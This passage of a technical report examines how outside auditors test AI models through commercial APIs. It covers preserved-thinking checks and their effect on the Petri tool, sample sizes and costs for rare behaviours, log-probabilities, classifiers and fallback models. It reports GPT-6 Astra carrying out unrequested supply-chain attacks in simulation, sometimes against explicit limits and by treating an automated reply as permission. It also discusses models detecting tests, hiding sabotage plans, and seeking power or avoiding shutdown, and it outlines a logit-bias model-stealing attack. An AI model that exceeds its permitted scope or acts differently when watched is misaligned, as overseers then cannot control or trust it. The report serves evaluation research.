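Customers can sometimes require a model to call a tool instead of replying in text, and can specify which one. An auditor might give the target a tool for deleting records and force a call, to see which records it picks. The objection to prefill applies here too, since the auditor has already decided that the model will act.

Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, and versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos reject forced tool calls. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* recommends offering the tool and explaining in the prompt when to use it. This is often the better design for an audit of tendencies, because the model remains free not to act. On Claude models that accept forced calls, a forced response begins with the call and contains no reasoning block.

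Switching reasoning off lets an auditor compare the same model with and without it. Souly and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is how they found that it mentioned a possible test more often when it reasoned. An ordinary customer can't repeat that comparison on the most capable Claude models:

| Claude model | Can customers turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5; Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | No |
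| Sonnet 5.5 | Only the reasoning before the first action, and not at the two highest effort settings |
| Opus 5, Haiku 5.5 | Yes, except at the two highest effort settings |
| Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and 4.7 | Yes |

The effort setting controls how much work the model puts into a response, including how much it reasons. An auditor can compare Opus 5.5 at low and high effort, but a difference could come from something other than the amount of reasoning.

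### Anthropic's preserved thinking rule

With most chat APIs, the customer resends the whole conversation with each new message. This used to make it easy for an auditor to reword an earlier message, swap the system prompt or add a tool, and the model would continue as though the conversation had always been that way.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a new restriction on editing conversations. When a customer sends back an encrypted reasoning block from an earlier reply, the API returns an error if the system prompt, the tools or the messages before that block have changed since the model produced it. Anthropic introduced this check to counter distillation, because people had been editing conversations to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning.

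Coverage depends on both the model and the age of the account:

| Model | Accounts created before August 31, 2026 | Newer accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Checked | Checked |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Not checked by default | Checked |

Anthropic began with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. Auditors who open a separate account for a research project are also in this group. Two teams could therefore run the same script on Opus 5.5 and only one would get errors, purely because they signed up at different times. With Fable 5.1, enforcement also depends on which provider serves the request, according to OpenRouter, which resells access to many models.

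The check allows customers to add messages at the end of the conversation, change settings such as the length limit, and remove reasoning blocks from the start. Removing a block from the middle invalidates every later block, because each block records the one before it.

Customers who need to edit earlier parts of a conversation can choose to drop the affected reasoning. The API then removes the first reasoning block that fails the check and every reasoning block after it, and the model answers without them. The response lists the removed blocks. According to Anthropic, batch requests drop the failing blocks by default instead of returning an error, so an auditor who uses batches to save money could change the experiment without noticing.

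On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a separate rule allows only the account that produced a reasoning block, or a linked account, to use it. If one team publishes a transcript and another team with an unlinked account tries to resume it from the tenth turn, the API drops the original reasoning without returning an error. The second team can therefore replicate the visible conversation but not the state the model was in.

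### Petri's actions under these rules

Petri's auditor agent takes many of the actions these rules restrict. Meridian Labs released version 3.0.9 in May 2026, before preserved thinking existed, so that version's documentation doesn't address the new check. The verdicts in this table are inferences from how Anthropic describes the rules and how Meridian Labs describes the actions. They assume a recent Claude model, an account the check covers, and a setup that returns the target's reasoning blocks with each request.

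| Action | Likely result | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Send message | Runs | Not needed |
| Simulate tool result | Runs | Not needed |
| Set system message | Runs at the start; a later change would fail | Add a new system message partway through |
| Create tool | Runs at the start; fails once the conversation contains reasoning | Declare all tools at the start, or define the new one in a system message |
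| Remove tool | Fails once the conversation contains reasoning | Withdraw the tool in a system message |
| Roll back | Runs | Not needed |
| Restart | Runs | Not needed |
| Prefill | Fails | A false earlier turn, for some purposes |
| End conversation | Runs, since it sends nothing to the target | Not needed |

Rollback is the most important action to keep working. It deletes everything after a chosen message, so the text before each remaining message is the same as when the target wrote it. There may be an exception if the agent created a tool on the abandoned branch and that tool stays on the target's list after the rollback, because the earlier reasoning would then fail the check.

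Changing the system message mid-conversation was once standard practice. *First audit*, a tutorial for an earlier version of Petri, taught users to find where the target had hesitated or refused, rewrite the system prompt, and retry with different prefills. Petri 3 blocks mid-conversation changes to the system message and has prefill off by default, so its defaults already avoid two of the conflicts.

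Tools are the biggest remaining problem. Meridian Labs describes changes to the target's tools as an ordinary part of each turn, alongside messages and tool results. An auditor agent may well decide on turn eight that the target needs a way to send email, but under the new check, adding that tool in the usual way would cause an error. Petri passes errors from the target's API to the auditor agent, which might then restart or abandon the idea, so the check could influence which scenarios get tested.

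Meridian Labs explains that users can avoid this with a Petri setting that fixes the target's tools before the audit begins, but the auditor agent then has less freedom to improvise. Anthropic's alternative is to announce a change in tools in a system message partway through the conversation. Since September 2026, a beta feature has let that message include the new tool's full definition. Petri's standard actions don't include this, so someone would have to add it.

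The announcement also changes the scenario. Previously, the email tool would have appeared to have been there from the start. Now the target is told partway through the conversation that it can send email, possibly just after it discovers a fraud. A suspicious model could take that timing as a sign of a test.

### What dropping the reasoning does to a test

An auditor can avoid most of these errors by letting the API drop the reasoning, but the target then loses part of its memory. Suppose the target privately concludes on turn three that the company is fake and decides to behave well until the test ends. On turn eight, the auditor agent adds a tool. Because the list of tools comes before the whole conversation, the API drops all the reasoning from earlier turns. The target can still see what it said and did, but not the suspicion behind it, so it may behave differently on turn nine. It could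 also lose a sabotage plan it had been following over several turns.

If a run with an added tool is also missing earlier reasoning, and the target model behaves worse than in a run without the tool, the cause could be the tool or the missing reasoning. The auditor can make the comparison fair by removing the same reasoning blocks from both runs. But the results then describe a model that is missing some of its reasoning, unlike the one customers use when they leave their conversations unedited.

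How much this matters depends on the model. Sonnet models before 4.6, Opus models before 4.5 and Haiku models up to 4.5 discard the reasoning from previous turns by default, so losing it is normal for them. Newer models keep it, so dropping a reasoning block changes how they normally run.

In some experiments, keeping the old reasoning would be worse. An auditor might want to know whether a target approved a suspicious payment because the first message mentioned that the chief executive was watching. If the auditor deleted that sentence but kept the target's reasoning, the reasoning would still refer to the chief executive several times. Dropping the reasoning removes those references, though the visible replies may still reflect the deleted sentence. Rerunning the conversation from the beginning avoids both problems, but the later turns will differ from run to run, so the auditor needs many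 more samples to isolate the effect.

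## Log-probabilities, sampling settings and rate limits

Auditors can usually observe a common behaviour by rerunning a conversation a few times. Many of the behaviours they worry about are probably rare, but a rare behaviour can still matter in a popular product. A model that covers up a mistake in one conversation out of 10,000 will do so about 100 times a day in a service that handles a million conversations daily. An auditor who runs a few hundred conversations will most likely see none of these cover-ups.

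### How many runs a rare behaviour takes

Suppose a behaviour occurs with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that a single run doesn't show it is 1 − p, so the chance that n runs all fail to show it is:

P(none in n runs) = (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, this has to be 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

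The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 runs, and the approximation gives 30,000. An auditor who sees nothing in n runs can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Petri 2.0's full run of 362 transcripts per target therefore can't exclude any rate below about 0.8%, or 1 in 120. Even that limit depends on the seeds being a random sample of the situations of interest, but people chose them deliberately.

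Measuring the rate of a behaviour takes far more runs than seeing it once. For n runs and a rate of p, the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), so 30,000 runs at a rate of 1 in 10,000 give an error of roughly 58%. Reducing the error to 20% takes 250,000 runs. Comparing two rates is just as demanding. An auditor who suspects that deleting one sentence from the prompt halves a rate of 2 in 10,000 needs about 235,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level.

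The judge's mistakes also become a problem at this scale. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 1,000, then 30,000 runs produce about 30 false alarms and three real cases, and someone has to read all of them.

### What 30,000 runs cost

The cost depends mainly on the length of each run. As of November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Anthropic bills reasoning as output, even when it returns no readable reasoning text.

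An audit with one question and one reply per run costs 2.4 cents per run if the prompt is 1,000 tokens long, the reasoning and reply together take another 1,000, and a simple text search can identify the behaviour for free. At that rate, 30,000 runs cost $720, or $360 with batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and collects the results later.

A 30-turn Petri-style audit is much more expensive. Assume the target starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions, and each turn adds 300 tokens from the auditor agent and 700 from the target, including reasoning that stays in the conversation. The finished conversation is only 32,000 tokens long, but the target processes the whole conversation again at every turn, for a total of 504,000 input tokens. At full price, the target alone would cost $2.44 per audit.

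Prompt caching reduces this cost considerably. The API stores the part of the conversation it has already processed, and Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store new text and $0.20 per million to reuse it. With caching, the target costs about $0.67 per audit. If the auditor agent is also Opus 5.5 and costs the same, and an Opus 5.5 judge reads at most 32,000 tokens and writes 1,500, the total is about $1.50 per audit, or $45,000 for 30,000 audits.

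Customers also face limits on speed. As of December 2026, the lowest limits that Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists for Opus 5.5, apparently those of the entry-level Start tier, are 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens per minute. Text reused from the cache doesn't count toward the input limit. Output is the bottleneck in both examples. At full speed, the 30,000 short runs would take 75 minutes without batching, and the 30,000 long audits about 2.3 days.

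The monthly spending cap is a much bigger obstacle. A customer who stayed on the Start tier, with its cap of $500, would need 90 months to pay for the long audits. This table shows the lowest rate that an auditor could exclude with 95% confidence after spending one month's cap and seeing nothing:

| Tier | Monthly cap | Short runs, in batches | 30-turn audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 110 |
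| Build | $1,000 | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 220 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 1 in 5.6 million | 1 in 44,000 |

On current Claude models, a small account's spending cap could cause the small samples that Charnock and colleagues warn about. The per-minute limits are unlikely to do so, at least for an auditor who can wait.

Anthropic moves accounts to higher tiers based on their usage history and standing, and customers can request a higher limit. New accounts may start in an Evaluation tier with lower limits than the Start tier. Anthropic also restricts how quickly usage can grow, so an auditor who launches thousands of conversations at once may get errors while below the normal limits. This restriction doesn't apply to batches.

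The estimates above hold only if every run produces a usable answer. Since September 2026, Anthropic has charged for some refusals that arrive before any output, including those it attributes to attempts to extract reasoning. An auditor pays for these runs but can't count them towards the 30,000.

### What log-probabilities add

The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an auditor can sometimes add up the tokens' log-probabilities to measure how likely a rare reply is, without waiting for the model to produce it. Suppose an auditor asks a target whether it would hide an error from its user, and one particular four-token reply that amounts to yes has token log-probabilities of −6.9, −0.4, −1.2 and −0.7. These sum to −9.2, and e^−9.2 is about 1 in 10,000. The auditor only has to score the reply once to get this figure, whereas estimating it by sampling would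 take tens of thousands of runs.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They could calculate the probability of a fixed reply in a single forward pass, in which the model processes the text once without generating anything.

A customer API that returns log-probabilities may still not let an auditor measure the probability of a particular reply. It typically gives values for the tokens the model wrote and a few of the most probable alternatives at each position. This is enough for a question that the model answers with A or B, if both letters are among the tokens returned. To score a longer reply that the model didn't write, the auditor has to supply the reply's opening and ask for the next token's probability, which requires prefill. Jones and colleagues make the same point about one of their own measures, the probability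 of a revealing keyword within a harmful answer.

### Behaviours that one scored reply misses

A model can usually express the same behaviour in many ways. If a target covers up its mistakes once in 10,000 conversations but has 10,000 equally likely ways to word the cover-up, each wording has a probability of 1 in 100 million. An auditor who scored one wording would get a log-probability of −18.4 and might conclude that the behaviour is 10,000 times rarer than it is. One reply's probability is therefore a lower limit on how often the behaviour occurs. Log-probabilities are most useful when a few tokens show the behaviour, such as a choice between two options or the name of the tool the model calls.

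Long agentic tasks make this worse. The target in the 30-turn audit writes 21,000 tokens. If their average log-probability is −0.5, the whole transcript has a log-probability of about −10,500, whether the target behaved well or badly, because any exact sequence of that length is extremely unlikely. An auditor can still score a single decision, such as whether the target calls a deletion tool or asks for permission. But that only gives the chance of deletion at that point in that conversation, not how often conversations reach that point.

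Hidden reasoning is a more fundamental problem. A reasoning model writes its trace first, and the probability of the reply depends on what the trace contains:

P(reply) = Σ P(trace) × P(reply | trace)

Suppose a target's reasoning leads to a cover-up in one trace out of 10,000 and to an honest reply in the rest. In an ordinary run, the reasoning has already settled on honesty before the reply starts, so a cover-up would have a probability close to zero. The auditor would still need about 30,000 runs to find a trace that leads to one. Log-probabilities for the reply would therefore save little on models that always have reasoning switched on, such as Opus 5.5, even if Anthropic provided them.

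### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues wanted to predict failures that a small test would miss. They call a prompt's chance of producing a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they studied how the maximum grows as the number of prompts increases.

They first transform each elicitation probability p into a score:

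ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For many distributions, the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If Q(n) is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n:

ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the result back into a probability. A made-up example shows what this does. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically one in a million among 100 prompts, and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts:

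| Prompts | −ln p for the riskiest prompt | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

Each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p by two-thirds, where p is the probability that the most effective prompt elicits a failure. A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would almost certainly find no failures, yet under this trend a much larger set would contain a prompt that elicits one in about 60 attempts.

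To test the method on misuse, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely two Claude models and their base versions (before further training as assistants) were to give a specific harmful answer. Using 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability of that answer across 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, this rose to 86%.

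These forecasts are useful for spotting a risk that grows with scale, but they are imprecise. Across all settings, their average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution of scores had an average error of 2.4. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

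An experiment on misaligned actions is closer to an alignment audit. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no prompt in the test set had raised that probability above one half, which is when a forecast is most useful. The researchers caution that answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions might not match what the model does in open-ended situations.

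An auditor without log-probabilities can estimate elicitation probabilities by sampling each prompt repeatedly. Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting any answer that contained a telltale keyword. They sampled 100 replies for each of 10,000 prompts, and 500 for substances where fewer than ten prompts had produced such an answer. Their forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

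A customer could run a smaller version of this with 1,000 prompts and 100 short replies to each. Under the assumptions used earlier, it would cost about $1,200 on Opus 5.5 in batches. But 100 replies aren't enough to distinguish a prompt that elicits the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts from one that never does. The method needs ten prompts with measurable rates, so an outside auditor couldn't use it to forecast a behaviour that is extremely rare on every prompt.

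Outside auditors also have to guess what prompts real users send, while a developer can draw on records of how people use its model. This matters because the forecasts assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones. Developers face limits too, because the researchers tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude and didn't study users who adapt their prompts to the model.

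### Which models return log-probabilities

OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities for some models, mostly when they don't reason. The details below come from customers on OpenAI's developer forum, so they may be incomplete or out of date:

| OpenAI model | What customers report |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Returns log-probabilities |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Accepts requests for the 20 most probable tokens |
| GPT-5.1 | Returns them with reasoning off, except when the customer requires a fixed output format |
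| GPT-5-chat | Returns none |
| GPT-5.3-chat and several other GPT-5 models | Reject the request |
| Reasoning models from o1-preview to o4-mini | Return none |

The GPT-4.1 nano request is from *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, and the comparison of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 is from *GPT-5.1/5.2*. A customer in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says log-probabilities have been unavailable on reasoning models since o1-preview in 2024. According to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, rejected requests return a message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". GPT-6.2 Astra is also a reasoning model, so it probably has the same restriction.

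Anthropic's API has historically not returned log-probabilities for any Claude model, and its release notes for October and early November 2026 list no change to this. Jones and colleagues could use Claude's log-probabilities because most of the team worked at Anthropic.

### What log-probabilities reveal about a model

Developers have a security reason to restrict log-probabilities. In the last step of producing a token, a model turns a list of internal numbers into one logit for every token in its vocabulary. The length of that list, called the model's hidden dimension or width, may be a few thousand, while the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. The logits can therefore vary in only as many independent directions as the model is wide, however many prompts someone tries.

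Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) turned this into an attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They collected logits for many prompts and counted the independent directions to calculate a model's width. From the same data, they could reconstruct the weights of its last layer, up to a transformation that the outputs don't reveal.

Commercial APIs returned log-probabilities for only the few most probable tokens, but some also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens through a setting called logit bias. "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" used this setting to push other tokens into the returned list and work out the missing values. It recovered the last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for less than $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it recovered only the layer's width, for under $200, and estimated that the whole layer would cost less than $2,000.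 OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive.

The attack reveals only a small part of a model, not enough to run a copy. But it also reveals the model's width, which gives competitors a clue to its total size, and Carlini and colleagues worried that later attacks might recover more. Distillation is probably another concern, because log-probabilities show the probabilities the model assigned to alternatives for each token, which gives a rival more information to train on than the text alone.

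Concern about leaking a model's width can't fully explain OpenAI's current restrictions, since customers could still get log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning off. OpenAI may also want to prevent people from using the reply's probabilities to learn about hidden reasoning.

Most audits need much less access than this attack did. An auditor estimating the probability of a few specific replies does not need logit bias or thousands of precise values. A developer could probably offer known auditors a restricted scoring service, with rounded values and a request limit, at little risk to its secrets. The service would help most with models that can answer without reasoning.

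### Temperature and other sampling settings

Auditors have also lost some control over how the API samples tokens. Besides temperature, many APIs have offered top_p, which limits sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, and top_k, which limits it to the k most probable tokens.

Raising the temperature makes improbable tokens more common. Suppose a target model chooses between an honest and a dishonest option with a single token, and picks the dishonest one once in 10,000 times at temperature 1. The odds at temperature T are the original odds raised to the power 1/T, so at temperature 2 the model would pick the dishonest option about once in 100 times. An auditor would need only about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, and could estimate the original rate from the results. For longer replies, this calculation requires log-probabilities.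 A high temperature can also make a model incoherent, so that its mistakes resemble bad behaviour.

Claude's API historically capped the temperature at 1, so this method was never fully available there. Customers could lower the temperature to make replies more repeatable, which helps when comparing two prompts but hides rare behaviours.

Anthropic has now removed this control from its newer models. According to the Claude Platform documentation, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a customer sets temperature, top_p or top_k to anything but the default, and Haiku 5.5 can reject these settings too. Anthropic's *API versions* states that, under the API version dated October 21, 2026, a request that includes any of the three returns an error on every model, even if the value is the default. An auditor may still be able to change the temperature on Sonnet 4.6 by using the previous API version.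 Anthropic's updated software libraries use the new version by default, so an old audit script could stop working after a routine library update.

OpenAI's rules on sampling settings vary by model. A customer in the forum thread *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* reports that more OpenAI reasoning models now accept temperature and top_p when reasoning is off.

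Losing control of sampling settings such as temperature does little harm to estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. If customers can't change the temperature either, runs at the default setting reflect what users get. The loss matters more for finding rare behaviours with few queries and for reproducing another team's results.

### How far auditors can cut the cost

Batch processing halves the price of short tests but can make long conversations more expensive. An auditor could submit turn one of all 30,000 conversations as a batch, wait for the replies, submit turn two, and so on. If the cached text expires between rounds, the target in the 30-turn example costs $1.22 per audit, compared with $0.67 at the normal price with caching. The judge is better suited to batching because it needs only one request per transcript, but batching it would reduce the $45,000 total by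 only about 5%.

Using Claude Haiku 5.5 as both the auditor agent and the judge would save more, reducing the total to about $21,000, nearly all of it for the target. But a weaker auditor agent may write less convincing scenarios, and a weaker judge may produce more false alarms. Replacing the target with Haiku would save far more, but the results would no longer be about Opus.

Targeted search by an auditor agent can make the biggest difference. If the agent finds a situation that raises the rate of cover-ups from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, 300 audits are enough for a 95% chance of seeing a cover-up. At $1.50 each, those audits cost $450, which fits within one month on the Start tier.

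The auditor then knows that the behaviour exists, but not how often users will encounter it. That also depends on how often the situation arises:

P(behaviour) = Σ P(situation) × P(behaviour | situation)

A situation that produces cover-ups 1% of the time adds 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate if it makes up 1% of real conversations, and nothing if it never occurs outside the audit. Jones and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that optimise for bad behaviour, which can find cases too rare to matter. These methods can also miss real problems by searching in the wrong place. A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret because the 3/n rule applies only to the situations the auditor sampled, and an agent that follows promising leads doesn't sample at random.

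Forecasts can help auditors decide where to spend a limited budget. Jones and colleagues compared two models for writing test prompts, a cheap one that could produce many and an expensive one that wrote better ones. Their forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The researchers also suggest sampling in stages and dropping prompts that are unlikely to be among the riskiest. An outside auditor can do this without log-probabilities, but the team did not measure how much it would save.

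Research credits can pay for some of these runs, but they don't reduce the number an auditor needs.

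## Which model and which filters produced the answer

Even an auditor who can afford 30,000 runs needs to know which system produced the answers. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are names for both trained models and the commercial services built around them. A service may add hidden instructions to a customer's request, apply safety classifiers, and send the request to a different model. The customer sees only the result, and any of these steps could explain a reassuring reply.

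### The parts of a served model

Hidden instructions are text that the model receives but the customer doesn't see. Auditors who use the API directly mostly avoid this problem because they write the system message themselves. Those who use a chatbot or a reseller have less control, since the service's operator may have added its own instructions.

Developers may also treat some users differently. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. People who test for harmful behaviour send many prompts that look dangerous, so they could plausibly be flagged. They would then be testing a more cautious model than most customers get, and the replies would probably not reveal this.

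Safety classifiers mostly look for harmful use. For Astra, OpenAI added a monitor that looks for misaligned behaviour by the model itself whenever the model uses tools in public deployment. The monitor is a sensible precaution, but it could interrupt the behaviour an alignment auditor hopes to observe.

### One refused request

Suppose an auditor casts Claude Opus 5.5 as a security assistant and asks it to check a company's login page for weaknesses. The scenario also puts another firm's server within reach, and the auditor wants to know whether the model leaves it alone. The very first request comes back refused. What the auditor can learn from this depends on what refused:

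| What refused | What the customer sees | What the auditor learns about the model |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier, before any output | A refusal code, usually with a category, and an empty reply | Nothing |
| A classifier, partway through the reply | A refusal code after some text | Perhaps something, from the partial text |
| The model | Ordinary prose, or a refusal code that names no classifier | It declined, for reasons that may be unclear |
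| The model, because of a hidden instruction | The same as above | It followed an instruction, and might have helped without it |

Anthropic gives customers some help telling these cases apart. *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories of refusal: cyber harm, biological harm, helping to develop competing AI models, attempts to extract reasoning, and a general category for everything else in the usage policy. The API also returns a short explanation. Anthropic warns that harmless work, including ordinary machine-learning work, can trigger most of these categories. An audit like Souly and colleagues', which gives the target the role of a research assistant inside an AI company, could therefore set off a classifier before the target can sabotage anything.

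Anthropic uses the same refusal code for classifier blocks and for the model's own refusals. The refusal's category identifies the classifier, but it can be empty when a refusal doesn't fit any named policy area. An auditor who gets an empty category may not be able to tell whether Opus 5.5 declined or a filter blocked the answer.

Older logs are even harder to interpret. In 2025, Anthropic explained the refusal code as "Claude refused to generate a response due to safety concerns", then pointed customers to its API safety filters. Anyone who counted these codes as evidence of Claude's good judgement may have included responses that a filter stopped.

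### When another model answers

Customers can ask Anthropic's API to retry a refused request on another model, a feature called fallback. They can name up to three substitutes or let Anthropic choose one based on the refusal category. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as the permitted substitutes for Opus 5.5.

When the API switches models after a refusal, the response names the model that answered and includes a marker where the switch happened. Anthropic stores a record of the switch for about an hour and may send later turns straight to the substitute. Those turns carry no marker, because no model has refused them, so the auditor has to check the model name on every reply. In a 30-turn audit of Opus 5.5 with a refusal on turn six, Opus 4.8 could write the last 25 turns, without Opus 5.5's earlier reasoning, which the API drops.

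When a refusal occurs partway through a streamed reply, the substitute model continues from the partial text, so the reply contains text from both models. If the customer waits for the complete reply instead, the API omits whatever Opus 5.5 wrote before the refusal, which might have been the only evidence of what the model was about to do.

UK AISI's open-source evaluation software, Inspect, records which model served each reply, according to AISI's *Fallbacks*. But its log shows a refusal code as "content_filter", which a reader could take as proof that a filter acted.

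Auditors can avoid these mixtures by leaving fallback off, but this leaves gaps in their data. Suppose classifiers stop 300 of 1,000 runs and the auditor sees no bad behaviour in the other 700. By the 3/n rule, the rate of bad behaviour in scenarios like those 700 is probably below 0.43%. The auditor can't set a similar limit for scenarios like the 300 blocked ones, which probably include many of the most serious.

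If a customer switches reasoning on or off between a tool call and its result, Anthropic disables reasoning for that request without returning an error. An auditor comparing Claude with and without reasoning should therefore check the responses for reasoning blocks instead of relying on the settings they sent.

### Claims about a product and claims about a model

Some audits don't need to determine whether the model or a filter refused a request. A regulator who wants to know whether teenagers can get dangerous advice from a chatbot should test the whole product, filters included, because that is what teenagers use.

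Auditors care about the model's own tendencies partly because the same model may run elsewhere with fewer filters. For example, the developer may use it internally or give verified customers a less restricted version. A filter can hide a bad tendency by blocking the model's output. It can also hide a good one by blocking harmful requests before they reach the model, since the auditor then can't see the model refuse them.

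Developers also distinguish between the model and its filters in their own tests. OpenAI ran its main tests of Astra's responses to harmful requests without system-level safeguards, to check that the model itself behaved acceptably. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, they relaxed some filters for each other's researchers.

### UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

The UK institute had this kind of access when it tested Astra before its public release. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), researchers gave the model a cybersecurity evaluation and checked whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. They simulated the whole environment with Petri, so no real system was at risk. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off because the researchers wanted to see what the model would attempt without them.

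Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others depend on) in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never completed one, though UK AISI gave it a smaller set of tests, as Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes. Help Net Security reports that Astra occasionally completed a full attack even after the researchers had explicitly limited the exercise to a list of local systems.

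Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The main limitation, according to Help Net Security, is that the models may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently. A model that treats its environment as simulated might attack more freely, so 29.2% is a poor estimate of what Astra would do on a real network. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative, but it could also reflect a difference in how readily the two models detect a simulation.

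By contrast, OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both findings can be true, because Astra may be better behaved in routine coding and worse when its task is to get through a cybersecurity test.

### What a customer could reproduce

A customer could build a similar experiment with Petri, but not repeat this one:

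| Part of the test | Could a customer reproduce it? |
|---|---|
| The simulated environment | Mostly, with scenarios similar to UK AISI's |
| The model | Only the released version, which may differ from the one UK AISI tested |
| Cyber classifiers off | No |
| Requests for permission | Yes, if the classifiers let the run get that far |
| The model's private reasons | No, because OpenAI withholds the reasoning |

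The classifiers matter most for the headline figure. Let b be the share of attacks that they would stop. The rate that a customer sees is then:

P(attack in the product) = P(attack without classifiers) × (1 − b)

Suppose, using invented percentages, that the classifiers stop 99% of Astra's attacks and 95% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's attack rate would fall from 29.2% to 0.29% and Sol's from 6.3% to 0.32%, so Sol would look slightly worse than Astra. The customer would need about 1,000 runs of each model for a good chance of seeing one attack.

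Counting the blocked runs would help only a little. The exercise is about cybersecurity, so a classifier might flag the task itself and stop the run before Astra has made any choice. To tell these runs from ones stopped after a choice, the auditor would need to know what Astra had written when the classifier stopped the run.

A test without filters doesn't measure the product as deployed. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published in December 2026, reports a test of GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability on a practice company network. It warns that the results don't reflect performance with the safeguards used in public deployment.

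### The same name at a later date

A served model can also change after an audit. On November 3, 2026, Anthropic announced that text from three existing models, Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark on certain platforms. A text watermark is a hidden pattern that lets software recognise machine-written text, usually created by slightly changing how the system chooses between likely tokens.

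The watermark probably has little effect on whether Claude deceives anyone. But an auditor who compares replies from October and December is comparing different systems under the same model name. On Sonnet 4.6, replies may lack the watermark if the customer changes the temperature or another sampling setting, so on the same day one team could get watermarked text and another could get text without it.

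OpenAI's models can also change after launch. OpenAI cautions that its figures for older models may come from later versions and differ from those it published at launch. An outside result for GPT-5.6 Sol needs a date, and the exact version if the API supplies one.

Retiring a model eventually prevents outsiders from replicating earlier tests. Anthropic gave customers two months' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was about a year old at the time. Cloud resellers may retire the model on a different schedule, but once they drop it too, no outsider can rerun the tests in which Souly and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 often suspected it was being tested. Anthropic recommends Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement, but results from that model can neither confirm nor refute earlier results from Sonnet 4.5.

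### Testing whether an API serves the model it names

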